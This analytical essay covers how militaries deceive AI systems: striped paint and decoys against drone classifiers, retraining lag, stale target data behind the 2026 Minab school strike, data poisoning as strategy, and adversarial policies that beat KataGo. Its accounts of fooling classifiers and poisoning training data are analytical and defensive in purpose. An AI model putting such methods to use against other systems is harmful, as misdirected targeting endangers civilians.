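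The Institute for the Study of War also reported that the Russians had placed many jammers along the front line instead of beside their targets. A small drone could therefore lose its link before the pilot saw anything to lock on to, too early for automatic steering over the last 300 metres to help. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

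Use of machine vision has since grown a great deal. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI guidance became common on FPV drones from 2025, and that larger winged drones with AI guidance followed in 2026, hunting supply trucks far behind the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision already in combat. These reports make the Institute's judgment about scale out of date, but they don't confirm the 70–80% success rate.

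Drone software may follow an object that a pilot has chosen or find one without help, and an enemy can disrupt these tasks in different ways. To follow a truck, the software mainly needs to match it with its own appearance a moment earlier, so an odd colour may not matter much and could even make the truck easier to follow. But to find trucks along a road, the software has to compare each object with what it learned in training. As drones did more of the searching, the Russians had more to gain by making a truck look unlike those in the training pictures.

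### Trucks in stripes

In late May 2026, pictures appeared on social media of dark green Russian army trucks painted with white stripes. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified at least two patterns, one like a zebra's and one of swirling leaf shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels. They resemble the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

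Ukraine was using drones such as the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000, to attack trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to RFE/RL, software on the Hornet may flag an object, an operator chooses it, and the drone attacks. Forest green and the letter Z, which Russian forces paint on their vehicles, are obvious cues for a detector to learn. Painted stripes cover much of the green and break up the truck's outline. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a detector's training data would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution".

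This explanation of how the paint could work is plausible, but neither expert had tested it on the Ukrainian software. A detector may rely on features that the stripes don't hide, such as the truck's shadow or its position on a road. Painted and unpainted trucks may also look much the same in infrared, especially at longer wavelengths. The Russians had tried something similar in 2023, when they laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. An American military technologist, Schuyler Moore, later said that this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remark makes it more credible that the stripes work, but recognising a plane from above is a different task from recognising a truck on a road.

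Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because engineers would retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The Russians would then change the pattern. Engineers could make some of the training pictures by using an image-editing model to paint stripes onto old ones, as Dutch researchers at TNO did with camouflage. The engineers also have an advantage because they can copy one new model to every compatible drone, while somebody has to repaint each truck by hand.

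Newdick raises the possibility of endless paint patterns, which could keep programmers busy for little gain. Training on many random patterns could teach the model to ignore paint and rely on shape, but some civilian trucks on the same roads have the same shape as military ones. The model would then lose any help that green paint or a Z gives in telling them apart. De Cubber similarly says that software trained to find military buses should not extend the category to school buses.

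The paint also makes the trucks easier for people to see. Humphreys says a person can easily see through the disguise, and Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. Newdick says programmers could also train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The paint can still help the Russians if an operator supervises several drones and looks closely only at what the software flags.

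Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that the software detects 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and that the operator independently notices 10% of plain trucks and 30% of striped ones. Together they find 82% of the plain trucks and 58% of the striped ones, so the paint works. If engineers then retrain the software to detect 80% of striped trucks too, it and the operator together find 86% of them. The striped trucks are then slightly easier to find than the plain ones, so their crews would do better to paint them green again.

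Nobody outside the two armies seems to know what the paint has achieved. Newdick wrote on 1 June that its effect remained to be seen, and Brave1 said only that the Russians kept testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians kept adapting. Axe wrote in late July that Ukrainian drones had been striking supply convoys relentlessly since the spring. The paint evidently hadn't stopped the campaign, but we can't tell from that whether painted trucks survived more often. To find out, somebody would have to compare losses of painted and plain trucks on the same roads, at the same times and against the same drones.

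### Decoy drones and a false radio call

The Russians also use fakes in the air. Their main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that they build as the Geran. Since 2024 they have sent unarmed decoys with it, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes them look enough like a Shahed for defenders to treat them as a threat. He cites media reports that about half the drones in these raids were decoys, and says each decoy costs less than $10,000.

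At these prices, a decoy can do its job by being shot down. In a raid of 100 drones, half of them decoys, a defender who can't tell them apart and fires one missile at each will use 50 missiles on decoys. At $500,000 each, those missiles cost $25 million, while the decoys cost the Russians less than $500,000. But Ukraine also has an interceptor drone, the Sting, which costs about $2,500. Fifty Stings cost about $125,000, which may well be less than the decoys cost. Cheap interceptors therefore remove much of the decoys' financial advantage even if recognition doesn't improve, though a crew chasing a decoy may still miss an armed drone.

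Acoustic sensors may also help. Ukraine's Zvook network listens for drones and missiles with microphones at stations that cost about $500 each, and a model classifies them by sound. A radar reflector doesn't change a drone's sound, though a decoy with the right engine might fool both radar and microphones. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on it, then updates all the stations remotely. Russia can hardly deny Ukraine this data, because every raid supplies more recordings.

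Maurin wants armies to aim deception at the software that classifies targets as well as at enemy commanders. He begins with a trick he played in January 2025, while serving in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. His unit didn't know who held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner, which revealed that the Russians held the trench.

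He thinks a new fake signature might fool a classifier the first few times, until engineers train it on confirmed examples. Even after that, rejecting decoys might use up computing capacity or analysts' attention. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", since the soldiers at the trench were people responding to a voice. He also discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he would profit if armies took his advice.

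The first part of the proposal is sound in principle, because a classifier has no basis for rejecting a fake that closely resembles its training examples. The claim about computing capacity is weaker, because many detectors use roughly the same computing time on a video frame whether it shows one vehicle or ten. Decoys are more likely to add work for the people who check the results. Armies could test this fairly easily by adding decoys to an exercise and measuring how many real targets the analysts miss.

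CSIS is more optimistic about recognising fakes, and writes that AI can pick out decoys and camouflaged targets that deceive the human eye. But it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for these systems, and says that they confuse both algorithms and operators. It gives no error rates for either. It also reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on recent combat data to keep up with new disguises, which suggests that a model trained only once would miss some of them.

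### Collecting the pictures

Ukraine has organised an unusually large supply of such data. Much of it comes from DELTA, the military's shared battlefield information system, which receives video from drones. The Defence Ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing, among other things, tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and staff keep adding more. A separate service, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on data for intercepting drones and other aerial targets. Its images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, including thermal cameras. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it to train and test their models inside a secure environment.

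Five million frames may contain less variety than you might expect. Video commonly has about 25 frames a second, so 5 million consecutive frames would last only about 56 hours. The ministry probably doesn't label every frame, but a model learns little more from several pictures of the same tank on the same afternoon than from one. Most of the frames also predate the newest disguises, such as the stripes.

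A vehicle is labelled as a target in the collection only if a drone films it and somebody recognises it, so the best-hidden vehicles are the least likely to be labelled. A model trained on the rest may do badly at finding them.

The same problem affects the ministry's statement that its software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video. The 70% appears to be recall. If the total comes from people labelling the video, vehicles that both they and the software missed don't count against the 70%. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, so nobody can tell how often the software marks a decoy or a tractor. It says the software detects each piece of equipment in 2.2 seconds, which would still be very useful to an operator with many videos to watch.

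Fresh data helps only if somebody can turn it into a working update. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, partly because small models run on cheap chips and partly because engineers can retrain them quickly. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50% efficiency with their drones, while those relying on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%. The units with programmers may also have had better pilots and equipment, so the programmers may not account for the whole difference. But a programmer in the unit can hear about a failure the same evening and start fixing it, while one at a supplier may not hear about it for weeks.

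Some problems need new hardware, which takes much longer than retraining a model. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which failed badly against Russian jammers. Its radio frequencies were fixed because Skydio had designed it to military requirements from the early 2010s, with little jamming in mind. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. By comparison, companies retrained Maven's detectors for Ukraine overnight once they had the images.

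### What a 14-day lag costs

A simple model with invented values shows how much the retraining lag matters. A drone's hit rate is 75% when its recognition model is current and 15% when it is stale. The enemy changes the appearance of all his vehicles at once every T days, and an updated recognition model reaches the drones L days after each change. Every new appearance differs from all the earlier ones, so old updates don't help.

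In each period of T days, the drones have a stale model for the first L days and a current one for the rest. If T is at least as long as L, then

average hit rate = [15 × L + 75 × (T − L)] / T = 75 − 60 × L / T

With a lag of 14 days and a change every 60 days, the average is 75 − 14, or 61%. If the enemy changes every 14 days, each new model arrives on the day it becomes obsolete, and the average is 15%. Changing faster gains the enemy nothing, because the drones are already always using a stale model.

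| Enemy changes every | Lag of 14 days | Lag of 7 days | Lag of 14 days, but 45% when stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 61% | 68% | 68% |
| 28 days | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| 14 days | 15% | 45% | 45% |
| 7 days | 15% | 15% | 45% |

The last column describes a model that copes better with changes it has never seen. Raising its stale hit rate from 15% to 45% halves the loss from each day of delay. This has the same effect as halving the lag, as long as the enemy waits at least 14 days between changes. If the enemy changes every week, the better model still hits 45% of the time, but faster retraining no longer helps. Engineers therefore have a reason to work on both retraining speed and the model's ability to handle new changes, which they could improve by training it on a wide range of invented paint schemes before any of them appears.

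Patt's estimates of the pace of change in Ukraine cover almost the whole range of outcomes in this model. He said a radio lasts about three months before somebody has to reprogram or replace it, and a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. If vehicles changed every 90 days, the model's average would be about 66%, and if they changed every 14 days, it would be 15%. Neither figure is a forecast, because Patt was describing radios and weapons, not vehicle paint. Theorists have proved bounds on learning under change, but to choose between these two cases we would need to know how fast this particular enemy can change.

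Real changes are usually less sudden. The Russians appear to have painted some trucks before others, and pictures on social media gave Ukrainian engineers early examples. If only a third of the trucks have the new paint, drones with a stale model still hit 75% of the plain ones, so the average hit rate is 55%. Painting also takes time and materials, and crews may dislike driving a truck that anyone with a camera can spot. A paint pattern may also stop working for good once the training data includes it.

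On the other hand, the enemy can choose when to change. An army could hide its new paint, repaint its trucks just before an offensive and face stale models for the first 14 days. During those days the drones would hit 15% of the time, even if their average over 60 days was still 61%.

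## Iran 2026: fast targeting with old or false data

Data can become outdated even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake.

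American forces were using the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model Claude in this war, so many people asked whether AI had chosen the school as a target. The published reporting points mainly to an old database and the people who decided to rely on it, and doesn't show that AI chose the school.

### A thousand targets in a day

Bateman and Manson report that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days and 7,800 by late March. The pace therefore fell from 1,000 a day to between 500 and 600 a day, and then to fewer than 200.

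A July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, from Senator Kaine's office (2026) says the first strikes used preselected lists of targets, which would help explain the fast start. It also means officers had more than 86 seconds to judge each target, because staff had compiled the lists beforehand and many teams worked at once.

To prepare a strike, staff have to find an object or take it from a list, decide what it is and whether they may attack it, work out its coordinates, choose a weapon and write the orders. Maven's detectors help find objects, and they had done badly when the Americans moved them to new places. Claude, a language model, did a different job. Manson said that language models were speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision, not finding targets through computer vision. A language model can, for instance, condense twenty reports about a site into one paragraph.

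The Decoder says in its headline that the military used AI to "pick thousands of targets", which could mean finding new ones or choosing from an existing list. A detector that searches video may mistake a bus for a missile launcher. A program that ranks or summarises a list will repeat any errors in the list. If its summary omits the date a site was last checked, the officer reading it is less likely to catch those errors.

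### The old record at Minab

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the Pentagon's database of possible targets, called MIDB. Each target has a number, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says military agencies and commands are responsible for maintaining the intelligence filed under that number. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated target data was already a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some of the data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

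Over a decade, evidence accumulated that the building in Minab had become a school. The satellite pictures from 2013, 2016 and 2025 in the table below come from CNN's reporting, and *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026) summarised that reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Airwars gathered the other public evidence, and The Decoder describes the analyst's note.

| Date | Evidence | Where it was |
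|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one site | Satellite picture |
| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance | Satellite picture |
| 2018 | Coloured walls | Satellite picture |
| 2019 | An analyst's note about the changes | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database |
| 2025 | A school website with photographs of pupils | The public internet |
| December 2025 | People apparently playing in the yard | Satellite picture |

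The analyst's note never reached the people who needed it. An American official quoted in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) said the staff who develop targets did not know the building was a school. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says staff used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for about three years, and the coloured walls were visible from space. If the date is right, the picture showed enough to raise doubts about the label, which was even older. Newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had compared them with the label.

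According to 袁, both MIDB and MARS flagged information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began.

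Short of time, analysts first updated the entries for mobile targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to American forces. When the war started, they had not reached many lower-priority sites, including the one in Minab. This order is understandable, because a launcher on a truck can be 20 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite photographs it, while most buildings keep the same use for years. But ordering the updates this way leaves out how many civilians an outdated entry might kill.

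The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places, and a current list might have helped prevent the error. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that the office stopped updating it after Hegseth cut its staff. It is not known whether continued updates would have covered Minab in time.

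The missile's guidance provided no further check that could have caught the mistake. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. A very accurate missile can still hit a school if it is given the school's coordinates. That Saturday was an ordinary school day. When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began phoning parents to collect their children, but according to several witnesses the first missile struck between about 11:15 and 11:20, before many parents had arrived.

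### What the Pentagon and the companies have said

Most of this account depends on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. An officer from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident at the school "correlated" with an American strike, but did not accept responsibility. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the Americans had done it. In July he said old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have led to the strike.

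On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). By 26 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still released nothing, according to Newsweek (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

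Cohen's sources said that by early July commanders had also not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. An American official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The official blamed the delay on several layers of failures going back years.

Palantir, the main builder of the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). Neither statement settles whether the software was at fault, and both companies have a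 commercial interest in the answer.

The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The entry was already wrong by 2019, before Claude existed, so Claude can't have created the error. Software could still have contributed, for example by moving the entry up the list or displaying it without its warning. If the platform kept detailed logs, investigators could see who opened the entry, what appeared on the screen and who dismissed the warning.

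Amodei's point about the final decision is only partly reassuring, because people approved the strike on Minab, reportedly despite a warning. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. An officer who approves a target using a false record is relying on the same error that produced the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

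### Why speed makes old data more dangerous

A target database can fail in a similar way to a trained model. It stores a label for each place, and its users assume that the label is still correct. In Minab the address stayed the same while the correct label changed from "base" to "school". This is concept shift, with the address as the input, and it could have happened without anyone intending to fool the Americans. The building had also changed in ways that a camera could see, unlike the white pickup with a mortar team under its tarpaulin.

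Such errors are easy to accept one at a time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets have entries that are ten years old, and that each year 0.2% of such sites become schools, clinics or homes. After ten years about 2% of the 300 entries, or six, are dangerously wrong. An officer in a hurry can correctly judge that any one of the 300 is 98% likely to be fine. If the army struck one of these sites a week, it would make such a mistake about once a year, but if it struck all 300 on the first day, it would make about six that day.

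In a slower campaign, forces also make fewer strikes before they can learn from the first mistake. Within about a week of the strike on Minab, staff had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, and evidence was emerging that outdated intelligence was partly to blame. At the pace Manson gives, American forces would have hit more than 4,000 targets in that week, compared with 350 at 50 a day. Cohen's sources add that Central Command then restricted access to the investigators' interviews, although these might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

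Fast software could also reduce the problem. If a careful check of one site takes an analyst four hours, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 eight-hour shifts. A program could compare old and new satellite pictures of every site overnight, search for schools listed at each address, and give analysts the 50 most doubtful cases first. It would miss some changes, but it would have had several chances to notice this school. Faster paperwork could make strikes safer, depending partly on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to hit more of them.

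### Launchers that survived

Analysts had updated their data on mobile targets first, yet many of those targets seem to have survived. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* cites reports of American assessments that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile missile launchers and was restoring access to sites the US had struck. Even a position recorded the same morning may be out of date if the launcher has moved since.

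The 70% is an upper estimate of what Iran could use, so it may include launchers that crews had repaired or dug out. We also can't tell from it how the others escaped. A launcher might have been underground, it might have driven away before the missile arrived, or a decoy might have drawn the strike. The Americans would need better recognition to deal with decoys, but only faster or more frequent pictures to deal with launchers that drive away. The total of 7,800 targets doesn't separate these explanations, because it could include hits on decoys or empty shelters, just as NATO's total in Kosovo could have included dummy tanks.

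### Corrupting data as a strategy

Enemies were already feeding computers false data in the Vietnam War. American forces placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process the signals so they could attack the North Vietnamese supply system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that this expensive project was at best mildly successful and that the enemy easily spoofed it.

*The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, 2026) argues that corrupting an enemy's data can become a military strategy now that AI analyses so much of it. It cites American use of Maven for targeting decisions in Iran, and the adoption by Russia, China and Israel of systems that guide work ranging from logistics to cyber operations. Iran has also reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. A country without a system like Maven can therefore automate some of its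 analysis, but its enemies can then try to mislead that analysis by corrupting the data.

Automation makes corrupting data more attractive partly because software reads far more than people can. A planted report that once had to convince an analyst may now affect a ranking or a map without anyone reading it. Suspicion alone can also create a lot of work. Suppose an army learns that an enemy has altered 100 of its million target records but doesn't know which ones. A random check of 1,000 records has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Checking all million records, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours.

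The attacker has difficulties too. He must break into the data or plant something the enemy will collect, and he often can't see whether the attempt worked. The defender can keep protected copies of old records. Comparing them with the current ones would quickly reveal the 100 alterations. Copies don't help if the data was already false when it arrived, but a fake that contradicts several other sources may attract attention.

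Some American writers want their own country to use this strategy. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes secret operations to poison the data on which adversaries train their military AI, and predicts "a decisive asymmetric advantage". The danger is that an adversary may keep firing while relying on a poisoned model that makes more mistakes. Making the model overlook tanks would protect their crews, but making it confuse tanks with buses would endanger bus passengers, who may well be the poisoning country's own citizens.

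International law may do little to protect civilian data from attack. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* examines the rule against intervening in another state's affairs and concludes that whether an act is coercive depends mainly on the outcome the attacker intends, and little on whether the data is public or private. Other law may also apply, especially in wartime.

Bresnick and Probasco warn that data corruption could also seriously affect civilian uses of data. The armed forces and the public often rely on the same sources. The school in Minab had a website and an entry in a local business listing, either of which could have alerted a target analyst. Reporters also depended on such sources. Within days of the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial satellite pictures to link the destroyed school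 to the attack on the base and to suggest that the targeting information was old.

If armies begin listing bases as schools to protect them, analysts will have a reason to distrust the listings of real schools. After a strike, investigators will also find it harder to prove what happened. In July Trump suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments in Minab might be "AI generated". Experts had already examined those images and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, but a similar denial will be harder to rebut once people know that armies fake such pictures.

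## Game-playing programs and opponents who search for their weaknesses

In a real war, it is hard to tell why a system failed. Maven's detectors had to cope with snow and jungle as well as enemies, and some Excalibur shells may have missed because crews entered the wrong coordinates. A failure in a game has far fewer possible causes. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself for as long as its builders can pay for the computing. If a program that beats the best humans keeps losing to a weak player, the cause must be the positions that player steers it into.

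In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by self-play, which means playing against itself and adjusting its neural network to favour moves that led to wins. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human.

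### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that could beat KataGo without being good at Go. They had it play against a frozen version of KataGo, which no longer learned. The new program started with random network weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a program that loses every game learns little, the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough.

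The first program they trained won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the program then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another program against the repaired KataGo.

This second program lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo can't come simply from being a better Go player.

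KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A supervisor watching that estimate would have had no useful warning. The same was true of the Air Force program, whose confidence was 90% when its accuracy was 25%.

People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players used the same method against several other leading programs. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, recalled that the weakness with rings had first come to light in about 2020 or 2021. It evidently had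 not been fixed by the time somebody started winning with it.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program's average strength depends on the positions it usually meets. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one self-play game in 10,000, and the program always loses when it does. This lowers its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct the error. An opponent who can produce such a ring in every game will win every time. This is covariate shift, because the opponent changes how often positions occur but not the right move in each one.

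KataGo's developer gave a more specific explanation in a discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network seems to estimate whether a group is safe by passing counts of empty points from each stone to its neighbours. If the stones form a ring, a count could travel around it and include the same points twice. But this method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, and self-play produced too few rings for the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident that the type of network and the lack of data together were the main reason for the weakness.

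*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives evidence that a chess network's mistakes can come from gaps in its training data. Researchers took puzzles that the network got wrong and ran the search from its own training procedure on them. The search's top move was correct in 99.4% of the puzzles. The procedure would therefore have taught the network the right answer if such positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did.

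In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new version beating the last but losing to an older one. This doesn't always happen. *GARIP* (2026) measures robustness by training a fresh opponent against a frozen program. In one small game on a three-by-four board, that opponent won only 25% of the time against a program trained by plain self-play.

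Wang and colleagues accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar weakness in a fighting game, where newly trained opponents beat one type of program in 91% to 96% of matches, depending on which side it played. Programs that had trained against a varied group of opponents were mostly harder to exploit. Even so, human players beat the tested programs fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

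### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings already on the board. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained a new attacker against the latest KataGo, then trained KataGo against that attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play until it played about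 as well as top humans.

| Defence | Games won by older attacks | Games won by a newly trained attack, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The transformer's result suggests that the type of network wasn't to blame, which makes self-play the likelier cause. The nine rounds are more discouraging, because KataGo was trained on a great many rings and still didn't learn to handle rings in general. To a human, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to deal with. The defended program seems to have learned to handle only particular kinds of ring, much as a detector retrained on trucks with one pattern of stripes might fail on trucks with another.

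One attack that didn't use rings got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from taking stones back. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search.

The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program that had gone through nine rounds, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where its training stalled. Tseng and colleagues also found that, over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A defender can therefore avoid most of the computing by waiting for the enemy to attack, but will lose some games first. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but nobody has shown this for Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death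 Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed the attacks on KataGo among the flaws of self-trained programs.

A match in July 2026 shows how much exploiting such a weakness helps a human player. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat KataGo by two games to one, apparently without any trick of this kind. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he received two extra stones and had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that quickly used up much of the open board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points. He probably gave up some points on purpose to stay safe, but without the extra stones he would very likely have lost, whereas Pelrine had beaten an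 earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

### A dogfight with perfect information

In August 2020, Falco, a program built by the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a simulator. This was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition DARPA held to see whether programs could learn close-range air combat. Falco had learned from at least 4 billion training examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

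*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that came second. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor errors, and it could act 50 times a second. C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) reported that experts commenting on the final said a pilot never has such perfect information in the field. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers tried to be fair to the human pilot by designing his headset to show the same information that the programs received.

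The scoring also suited a program with perfect aim. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. Nobody had to fire a real shell or worry about missiles. Falco took shots that pilots would never take in training, according to Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA. He also noticed that it often made a basic mistake, turning away from the other aircraft towards where it expected that aircraft to go. It recovered because it aimed so well and because its opponents took the bait.

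An opponent with time to study that mistake might have learned to exploit it, but the pilot had only five rounds. The attacker that beat KataGo, by comparison, needed the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Five wins are also weak evidence of the program's average win rate, since a program that wins 55% of its rounds will win five in a row about one time in 20.

The organisers' self-play method could easily have missed an opponent like that one. DeMay and colleagues kept old versions of their programs as practice opponents, gave each a chess-style rating, and usually picked higher-rated ones more often. This is a sensible way to build skill, but a player that beats the champion and loses to amateurs would get a low rating, so the champion would seldom practise against it.

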